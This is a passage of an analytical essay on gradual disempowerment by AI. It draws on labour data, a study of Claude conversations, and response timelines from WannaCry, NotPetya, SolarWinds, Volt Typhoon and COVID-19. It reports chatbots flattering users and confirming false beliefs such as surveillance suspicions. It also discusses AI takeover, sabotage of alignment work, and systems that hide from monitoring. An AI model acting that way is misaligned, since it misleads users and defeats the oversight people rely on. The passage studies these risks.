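Davidson objects on economic grounds that income has to go to someone. If wages disappear, all income becomes income from capital, and people own the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax away more than half of anything above that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents and predicts that some of these companies will grow rich, but it says humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

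Legal ownership may be weaker protection than it sounds, because it depends on the state to enforce it. A person who lives entirely off investments has no wage to fall back on if the state stops doing so. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal authority after losing the power that came with it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. However, this example only partly supports the case for a quiet loss of control, since English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, all of which were obvious at the time.

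Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that states might neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. But Davidson doubts that the process would also disempower the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. If those people kept their power, the likely result would be an extreme concentration of power. Davidson guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than one in which everybody loses power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

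If Davidson is right, much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe falls outside the strict definition of loss of control, because somebody would still control the AI. The difference might not matter to the citizen in year 15, but it would matter to responders, because a small group of powerful people, unlike a market trend, can be sued, taxed or voted out, at least in the early stages.

Davidson also expects the same few dozen people to have truthful, superhuman AI assistants that would warn them if they were about to lose power. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and each would have reason to keep it because they would deal with each other repeatedly. This is a strong objection to accounts in which the powerful fail to notice what is happening. It is weaker against accounts in which they notice but still cannot agree. Governments, for example, have responded slowly to decades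 of clear warnings about the climate.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) questions the old idea that an AI system is safe if it only answers questions, and analyses how people can gradually lose power when such a system optimises for something else. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. It concludes that even a system devoted to human welfare, if it were the only one and had no competitors, could rationally leave people with only formal authority. Both results are theoretical, and neither applies to an adviser that is honest about its own influence and content for people to use their veto. Davidson's objection depends on such advisers existing and on leaders choosing them.

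Another dispute is about when to work on the problem. Davidson thinks people should work on the risks of an AI takeover or a coup now, because either might become apparent only when it was too late. He expects gradual disempowerment to unfold visibly, so people could study it as it happened and use better AI to respond. They would also all want a solution if everyone were sinking into poverty.

This reasoning assumes that the symptoms appear before the response window closes. In the invented country they don't, because incomes are still rising in year 15, when workers have already lost most of their leverage. Doctors have watched drug-resistant infections spread for decades, so a slow, well-understood harm can continue despite many opportunities to stop it. But Davidson's point is a good argument against drastic measures today. Kulveit and colleagues say the tipping points still need research,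 and if the window is 40 years long, using five of them to learn more would be sensible.

Davidson's most fundamental objection is that the scenario requires misaligned AI. Systems that truly served people's interests would not continue trends that harmed people, and badly misaligned systems would seize power, as in the familiar takeover story. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires AI that is only partly misaligned, and Davidson doubts that this state would last. Millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would be either aligned enough to keep improving it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

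Kulveit and colleagues hold that society can drift even while each AI system does what its instructions say. A ministry's system might maximize revenue while a company's system minimizes the tax it pays, and both could follow their instructions perfectly without serving the citizen. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whom the AI is supposed to serve, so some of the disagreement is about what the word means. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter calls current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. Another replies that corrigibility, roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, would solve this sort of problem. Corrigible systems would make containment easier, but people would still have to notice the problem and agree to give the correction.

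Davidson also builds the best version of the scenario that a critic could accept, and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI products. Customers reward systems that flatter them and give them an edge over other people, and adopt beliefs that justify using these systems. A shrinking minority still wants an AI that tells them uncomfortable truths. This version requires that users like being misled, which researchers can check, but it doesn't require an AI system to seek power.

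### What chatbot users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

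Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These two rates are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

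The ratings are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. Although severe cases of potential reality distortion are rare, the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them daily.

The finding most relevant to Davidson's scenario comes from a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which often included expressing regret. A developer who relied on such ratings to detect harm would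 therefore find that users seemed satisfied in most of these cases. We can't conclude that users preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid answer.

In this second set, troubling conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not determine why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

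All this concerns individuals, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whether institutions need people. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe the larger scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. They suggest one connection between the two, which their study doesn't test. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those working with AI win while their output drifts away from what they value, important work could drift away from those values too.

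Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, used ethnographic methods to study 51 daily chatbot users in much greater depth. They found that people's use of chatbots depends on where they feel they gain agency. This finding helps balance the evidence from a study designed to look for harm. It can't settle whether people are being disempowered, because a person who was losing influence might also feel more capable than ever.

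### Jobs, wages and the labour share

The economic premise is easier to test, since it predicts that employers will need people less. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

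Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

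AI may not be the main cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also report that some of the divergence predates generative AI, that the effect shrinks once they account for education, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Using household survey data, the Dallas Fed found only a modest change by September 2025, with the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations falling from 16.4% to 15.5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

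If AI is causing the gap, it is doing so quietly. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and someone who was never hired has no dismissal date and no employer to blame. The shortfall in hiring could also make any later attempt to take work back from machines slower, because today's beginners are the experts of the 2040s. But employers clearly still need most of their workers, so the argument's central premise describes a possible future.

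The figure closest to that premise is the labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines as the pay of workers in a sector divided by the value of the sector's output. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and stood at 53.7% in early 2026. Barr of the Federal Reserve put it at 52.8% for the second quarter, in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its labour share index fell by a further 0.7% in the third quarter, while productivity rose by 3.6% and hourly pay by 2.9%. As in the statistician's invented country, output and pay grew while workers' share shrank.

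AI cannot have caused most of this decline in the business sector, which Barr dates from 2001, two decades before chatbots could have contributed. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The long decline also complicates the starting point of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes labour's share of American output as stable at around 60% for over a century, though that claim rests on a different data series that covers the whole economy.

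Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the share for early 2000 as 63.9%, so it has dropped by about 11 percentage points since then. The government publishes this series every quarter, but it doesn't measure whether American workers also lost political influence, which is harder to determine.

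## WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon: visible attacks and hidden intrusions

Computer intrusions can be dated, at least in hindsight, unlike the loss of political influence by a country's workers, so they make it possible to measure how long each link of the response chain takes. WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks of 2017, locked computers around the world and displayed a message on the screen. In the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in 2020, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2023, foreign spies entered American networks and hid there. The attackers got in through unpatched software, stolen passwords and tampered updates. People directed all four operations, so none of them was a loss of control over AI, but the defenders still had to notice, verify, decide and contain.

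### WannaCry: an accidental rescue

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reconstructs what happened in England's National Health Service (NHS), which suffered badly although the attackers had not singled it out.

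The attack began at about 9 am British time. The trusts that run England's hospitals started to report trouble late in the morning, and NHS England's emergency team heard about it at 1:06 pm. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, but officials did not decide until 6:45 pm that it would lead the response. In the meantime, staff rang NHS England, the police and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency. The Department of Health had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally.

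By 6:45 pm the WannaCry worm had already stopped locking new computers. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher. Hutchins came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm, obtained a copy of the worm and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to count the infected machines, as he had done with several thousand other addresses. He did not yet know that the worm checked this address before encrypting anything and shut itself down if it got an answer.

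Hutchins did not know this. Early that evening a colleague wrongly told him that registering the address had set off the encryption. He learned the truth by running the worm on a test machine, where nothing happened. When he blocked the address and ran it again, the worm locked the machine. He had therefore contained the worm hours before he confirmed it. The fix was also fragile, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could delete the check and start again.

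The worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts in the few hours before the rescue. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, in some cases because they had switched off their own systems when no central advice arrived. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated from these that about 19,500 were lost in total. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer were affected. No trust reported harm to a patient.

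The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost of WannaCry to the NHS at £92 million, of which £72 million was for IT work after the attack. The department calls this figure approximate because nobody systematically collected the costs at the time, even though the attack made headlines worldwide.

Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months before the attack. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital told trusts to install it. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that the fix would have protected. But the department had no formal way to check whether trusts had installed it. NHS Digital had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts, all of which failed, and it had no power to make them improve. On the day of the attack, officials set up a way to check within hours and told trusts to report back by midnight.

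WannaCry was a noisy attack, but it exploited something much like a diffuse failure. The warnings and failed inspections were on record, and no rule set how many failures would amount to an emergency. In July 2016, two reviews had also warned the department about cyberattacks, but it did not publish its formal reply until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

### NotPetya: ten quiet weeks and a few loud seconds

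NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, and spread partly through the same flaw in Windows. Its main target was Ukraine, but it reached companies around the world within hours. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and infected part of a transport hub's network in 16 seconds, too quickly for a committee or security team to meet.

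At the Copenhagen headquarters of Maersk, then the world's largest shipping company, an IT worker watched the screens around the office go black one after another. Within half an hour, staff were running down corridors and shouting at colleagues to unplug their machines, but disconnecting the whole network took more than two hours. In the response formula, D was almost zero, but C alone was longer than W.

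*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how the attack paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports, where crane operators could not load or unload ships. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. The attack had wiped every connected copy of the servers that controlled who could use the network, about 150 of them. The rebuild was possible only because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline, so its copy survived. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so employees flew the copy to England.

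A White House assessment put NotPetya's worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) describes how a Pennsylvania hospital group also lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

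Before NotPetya, Maersk's IT executives had flagged outdated systems and a lack of internal barriers to stop an infection from spreading. Staff had planned and budgeted a redesign, but the company never carried it out because it did not count towards IT executives' pay. WannaCry had already shown how much damage attacks through the Windows flaw could do, yet millions of computers still lacked the fix.

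This is some evidence against the idea that a medium-sized warning shot will prepare people for something worse, which is part of Christiano's argument about small failures. But people had only seven weeks to learn from WannaCry, and the fix alone would not have been enough, because once NotPetya was inside a network it could use stolen passwords to reach computers that had the fix.

NotPetya struck on 27 June, but the attackers had begun work much earlier. WeLiveSecurity's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found hidden access in the 14 April update to a Ukrainian tax program, released 74 days before the attack. Two more tampered updates followed in May and June. A defender who had found any of them could have warned customers while their computers still worked. NotPetya was thus a concealed failure until the attackers chose to make it noisy, and its victims learned of it only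 when they had almost no time left to respond.

### Seven months to name a culprit

Both attacks looked like ordinary extortion, but their ransom messages were misleading. Paying WannaCry's ransom did not unlock the victim's files, and no key existed that could unlock files encrypted by NotPetya. On the evening of 27 June 2017, people outside Ukraine were still debating whether criminals or a state had launched NotPetya. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, almost eight months later. US prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020, more than three years after the attack.

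Attributing WannaCry took about as long. The Hill, a Washington news outlet, described press reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had traced the attack to North Korea by June 2017. British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October, and the American government did so in December. At the White House briefing that month, the homeland security adviser Tom Bossert denied that this was too slow and said the priority was "to do it right and not to do it fast". Investigators had to establish who had carried out the attack and on whose behalf.

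If the reports about the NSA are right, much of the delay came after its analysts had reached a conclusion. Checking with allies and deciding what to say in public also take time. A cabinet in a real AI emergency might have a usable private answer sooner than these dates suggest, but probably not within the week the simulated crises allowed.

Bossert also conceded that the US had been partly lucky, because a programmer had found a way to stop WannaCry. "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky," he said. Maersk had also been lucky by then, in Ghana.

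### SolarWinds: spies in the monitoring software

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that US government agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, cites the company's chief executive as saying that intruders entered its systems as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. In spring 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent tampered updates to thousands of customers, and the spies chose the customers that interested them most for closer attention. US officials eventually counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims.

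Nothing stopped working. The harm was the theft of information, and many victims could not tell how much the spies had taken.

Government monitoring missed the campaign for several reasons. EINSTEIN, the main federal intrusion-detection system, looked for signs of known attacks, and this one was new. The update came from a trusted supplier and had a valid digital signature. Its malicious code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, and then its traffic resembled Orion's normal traffic. The spies used servers inside the United States, where the NSA has little authority to conduct surveillance. Agencies had also given Orion broad access to their networks so that it could monitor them.

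FireEye, a private security company and one of the victims, found the spies in late 2020. It noticed that an employee's account had a second phone registered for logging in. When someone from the security team called, the employee said the phone belonged to somebody else. FireEye discovered that intruders had stolen the hacking tools it used to test clients' defences, and followed the trail back to Orion. It announced the theft on 8 December and published its findings about Orion on 13 December.

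The discovery is not very reassuring, because it depended on a victim with exceptional skills, a small mistake by the spies and an employee who answered the phone. If the spies had left FireEye alone, the campaign might have gone on for much longer.

On the day FireEye published its findings, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected software. Nobody disputed that Russian spies in government networks were a problem. US agencies said in January 2021 that the operation was probably Russian, and the government formally attributed it to Russia on 15 April, four months after the discovery.

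It took longer to find out where the spies had been. House Oversight Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that six agencies lacked the records to determine what had happened on their networks. GAO also found that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. On 19 April 2021 the White House ended its emergency coordination for SolarWinds and a separate attack on Microsoft Exchange, citing more patching and fewer victims (*Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology*, 2021). But in June, CISA was still helping several agencies remove the SolarWinds intruders.

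### Volt Typhoon: access kept for later

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Microsoft's analysts found the group while investigating an intrusion at a US port. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and several governments publicly described the group and linked it to China. China denied the link. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

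The agencies believed that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure during a future crisis or war, a purpose worse than espionage. The group had caused no blackout that would have exposed it. It mostly used real accounts and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so it left few traces and little malicious software for a security team to find.

One small victim was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. It learned of the intrusion in November 2023, when the FBI called. The group had been in its network for more than 300 days. A utility of that size had little chance of catching a foreign intelligence operation on its own, and the FBI could warn it only because investigators elsewhere already knew what to look for.

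Volt Typhoon has been only partly contained. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete malicious software from hundreds of home and small-office routers, which the group had been using to disguise its traffic. This closed a route into victims' networks but did not remove intruders already inside them. Owners who restarted an unprotected router could also expose it to reinfection.

Removal is difficult to confirm because someone has to show that no stolen password, altered setting or forgotten device still lets the group in. Investigators in 2026 had the same trouble with other spies, who hid malicious software on routers and other network equipment. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that this software often survives both a clean-up and a restart. The equipment stores little evidence, so security teams may be unable to confirm that an attacker is present or work out what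 to remove.

This is also the best guide to the Volt Typhoon situation in 2026. A utility that the group entered in 2019 and that kept its logs for 90 days lost the record of the break-in long before anyone knew the group existed. The utility can search again, change every password and replace old equipment. Even if it finds nothing more, it cannot prove that the group has left.

### Dwell time and the intruders nobody counts

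Security companies measure this kind of delay as dwell time, which is how long an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, an investigations firm that FireEye owned at the time of SolarWinds and Google owns now. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for the attacks the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before.

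The overall median of two weeks combines very different attackers. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to network equipment, averaged 393 days.

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outsider told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%, usually to demand payment. According to a summary of the same research on longform.social, intruders went undetected for a median of 25 days when outsiders raised the alarm and nine when victims found them. Outsiders aren't necessarily slower, since they may be finding the better-hidden intruders, as the FBI did in Littleton.

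An intrusion also counts as detected when the attacker sends a ransom note. If more criminals send one after a week, the median time to detection falls, even though defenders have become no better at finding spies.

The larger problem is that dwell time can be measured only after someone finds the intrusion. Mandiant's figures cover only its own investigations, so they leave out every victim that noticed nothing and those that called another firm.

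An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 intruders enter company networks in a year. Forty-five are criminals who demand money after 10 days. The other 55 are spies, and investigators find 20 of them after 120 days and never find the rest. The median stay in the 65 known cases is 10 days. If we could count all 100 and ranked the undiscovered spies' stays as the longest, the median would be 120 days.

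If investigators became much better and found 30 of those 35 hidden spies after 400 days, the published median would jump from 10 days to 120, and defenders would appear to be doing worse even though they had improved. The rise in Mandiant's median from 11 days to 14 is ambiguous for the same reason. Mandiant links it to more cases of espionage and North Korean IT workers, but there could have been more of these intruders or victims could have caught more of them.

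Even the known intrusions may have lasted longer than the evidence shows. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so an investigator who arrives after a year may be able to date only the oldest surviving trace. An AI developer or regulator that reported how quickly it caught misbehaving systems would face all these problems, and the public would learn little from a reassuring median detection time about the systems that hid successfully.

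### What the dates support

| | WannaCry | NotPetya | SolarWinds | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | 12 May 2017 | 14 April 2017, through a supplier | January 2019, at the supplier | Early 2019 or before, in some networks |
| **Discovery** | Same day; victims saw ransom demands | 27 June 2017; victims saw their screens lock | Late 2020; FireEye noticed an unfamiliar phone | Public in May 2023; Microsoft was investigating an intrusion at a port |
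| **Containment** | Same day, by accident | Within hours at Maersk, after most of the damage | Order to disconnect in December 2020; removal unfinished in June 2021 | Partial; removal hard to confirm |
| **Public attribution** | October 2017 (UK), December 2017 (US) | February 2018 | April 2021 | May 2023 |
| **Main harm** | At least 80 NHS trusts disrupted | More than $10 billion worldwide | Data stolen from about 100 companies and nine agencies | Access that could allow sabotage |

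Noise made detection much faster. Defenders noticed the worms within hours of their starting to spread, but took about two years or more to find the hidden intrusions. Noise did not obviously speed up attribution. Governments took at least five months to blame anyone for WannaCry and almost eight for NotPetya, but only four for SolarWinds after its discovery, and they named China on the day they disclosed Volt Typhoon.

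Quiet attackers aren't necessarily easier to identify. Investigators could study Volt Typhoon privately before they published, so its public dates leave out much of the work. Counted from the first break-in, attribution took 27 months for SolarWinds and more than four years for Volt Typhoon's earliest known victims. But the noisy attacks don't support the idea that when an emergency is obvious, investigators will quickly identify who caused it.

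Noise also came too late to help much, because the worms were already doing damage when they became visible. Defenses already in place, such as an installed fix, internal network barriers or an offline copy of essential data, did more to limit the harm than alertness on the day. Maersk's staff could see exactly what was happening and still lost their network.

The victims of the hidden intrusions had time to respond but did not use it because they did not know about the intrusions. For most of 2020, an agency could have cut off the spies' access through Orion by disconnecting that one program, and utilities had years to look for Volt Typhoon before it sabotaged anything. SolarWinds' victims lost information throughout, but there was still enough time for careful investigation and even for new laws. A faster cabinet meeting would have done nothing for Littleton, though an extra day of warning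 would have helped Maersk a great deal.

Four famous cases cannot show how common each pattern is. People remember the worms because they were disastrous, and know about the two espionage campaigns because somebody found them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

WannaCry and NotPetya followed fixed instructions. Hutchins could stop every copy of WannaCry at once because each made the same check and could not skip it. AI agents could notice that a method had stopped working and try another, as the human spies did, while also copying themselves at a speed closer to a worm's. None of the four cases combines these abilities. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, carried out by AI agents, is a closer comparison.

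Attribution would also give governments different options if an AI system were out of control. In the four cases here, they could indict Russian officers, denounce North Korea or negotiate with China, and Volt Typhoon's restraint depended on people with their own reasons to avoid a war. Identifying the developer of a runaway system might help responders find its servers or understand its weaknesses, but the developer could not make it stop. NotPetya offers a weak parallel. Its makers could not control where it spread, and it went back into Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft.

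Recovery was easier in these cases than it might be with AI. Maersk could rebuild because its employees knew how the company worked and could take bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts in the meantime. An organisation that had lost its experienced staff, like the welfare agency described earlier, might have to rely on the suspect system to carry out the repairs.

The largest difference is that intruders caused all these incidents, whereas a diffuse failure of control over AI may involve no break-in. The closest parallel in these cases is the victims' own inaction. NHS trusts left a fix uninstalled for weeks, and Maersk paid to plan a redesign and then shelved it. Insiders knew about both problems, but neither became urgent until a worm struck.

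## COVID-19 and antimicrobial resistance: an acute emergency and a chronic one

Governments have been neglecting dangers that experts understand for longer in public health than in computer security. Most governments neglected COVID-19 for several weeks in early 2020, and they have neglected antimicrobial resistance for decades. Resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. It grows so slowly that no particular week of delay has ever seemed to matter, whereas COVID-19 spread so fast that a week's delay could cause thousands of deaths.

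### Thirty days to the alarm, fifty-three more to lockdown

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response in 2020 to review what had gone wrong. The panel's *COVID-19* (2021) finds little fault with the first step, detection. In the last two weeks of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed clusters of unusual pneumonia and sent samples to commercial laboratories, where sequencing found signs of a new coronavirus resembling SARS. On 30 December the city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and by the end of that day the WHO had heard about the outbreak through three separate routes, including an email from Taiwan's disease control agency. The WHO alerted every government on 5 January.

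This account is favorable to the local authorities. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues, so there was also some concealment, but it did not keep the outbreak secret for long.

Verification took longer. The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 3 January, but its first mission did not reach Wuhan until 20 January, the day Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. Until then, the WHO had told governments that such spread was possible. The Panel thinks the WHO should have told them to assume it was happening, given what doctors already knew about respiratory infections.

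The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. It met again a week later, and on 30 January the WHO's director-general declared a public health emergency of international concern. This is the highest alert under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks. At the time of the declaration, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Panel believes the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by about eight days.

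Much more time passed after the alarm. The committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts, but only a minority began to do so. Many governments apparently didn't realise that this was the highest alarm available, and pressed the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term the Regulations did not then use. The WHO did so on 11 March, when 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries. Italy had locked down two days earlier, and the United Kingdom followed on 23 March.

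In the UK, 83 days passed between the first international reports and the lockdown, 30 before the emergency declaration and 53 after it. If the committee had made no mistakes, the declaration would have come about a week earlier. The declaration was a kind of escalation threshold, but it did not commit governments to any particular measure, so each government had to decide again whether it was facing an emergency.

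According to the Panel, most countries used February badly because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The exceptions included several Asian countries that had built central health agencies and clear chains of command after SARS hit them in 2003. Some countries with experience of Ebola also quickly adapted what they had used against that very different disease. In the Panel's review of 28 countries, those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively did much better than those that waited.

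This counts against Christiano's worry that societies which handle small failures well will be less ready for a large one. NotPetya hit Maersk despite the warning from WannaCry, but the company had less than seven weeks between the two worms to prepare, whereas governments had 17 years after SARS to hire staff and set aside budgets.

### What Britain did not know

The Panel's contrast between fast detection and slow action works for the world as a whole. Within a single country, delays in detection and delays in action are harder to separate, because a government may know that a virus exists without knowing how many of its citizens have it.

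The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, reports that the UK had too few tests and too little surveillance to see the virus spreading. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had thought. Testing rules made the undercount worse. In the early weeks, many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so most of the cases they found had a link to China.

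According to BBC News, the Inquiry found that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that the government's scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they, too, were unaware of how widely it had spread. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, was also reluctant for the UK to be the first country to give up containment.

So late detection accounts for only part of the British delay in acting. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, concludes that the warning signs were there once scientists knew that China had far more serious illness than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. All four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would be infected. "February 2020 was a lost month," Hallett writes in *Module 2 Report*, in nearly the same words as the Panel. *Government response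 to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the prime minister did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March.

The autumn of 2020 is better evidence than the spring that ignorance was not the main problem. By September, Britain had far more tests, better data and a much clearer understanding of the virus, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. England still brought in restrictions that were too weak to stop it. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". Scottish ministers quickly imposed strict local measures, and cases there grew more gradually. Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's failures inexcusable.

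### Why a fast threat looks small

Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If cases double every three days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by

2^(*t*/3)

A week's delay multiplies cases by about 5 (2^(7/3)), and two weeks' delay by about 25 (2^(14/3)).

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments intervened, whereas most early estimates were five to seven days. They also found that restrictions typically made no visible difference for at least nine days, because people take time to fall ill, reach hospital and get a test result. Nine days is three doublings, so cases could grow eightfold before anyone could tell whether a measure was working.

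An invented example shows how this affects a minister's judgement. A country's hospitals can admit about 2,000 COVID patients a day. On day 0 they admit two, and admissions double every three days. The government has a measure that would stop the growth in infections on the day it begins, but admissions would keep rising for another nine days because those patients would already have been infected.

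| Day the government acts | Admissions that day | Peak admissions nine days later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 81 |
| 14 | 51 | 406 |
| 21 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 28 | 1,290 | 10,321 |

Day 21 is the last day when acting can keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, give or take a few patients, yet seven-eighths of their capacity is still free. A minister who proposes closing schools that day will have to explain why to people who can see the empty beds. By day 28 the need to act is obvious, but it is too late to protect the hospitals. On day 7 the whole country has ten new patients, but acting then would have kept the peak 25 times lower than acting on day 21.

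According to a paper that Whitty sent the prime minister on 18 March 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), COVID patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds, and the rest would fill in 15 days if nothing slowed the spread. That estimate assumed that numbers doubled every five to six days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, or 15 days if each takes five days and nine if each takes three. Pellis and colleagues found that restrictions also took nine days to show up in the figures, so if the faster rate was right, the beds could have filled before the government knew whether its measures had worked.

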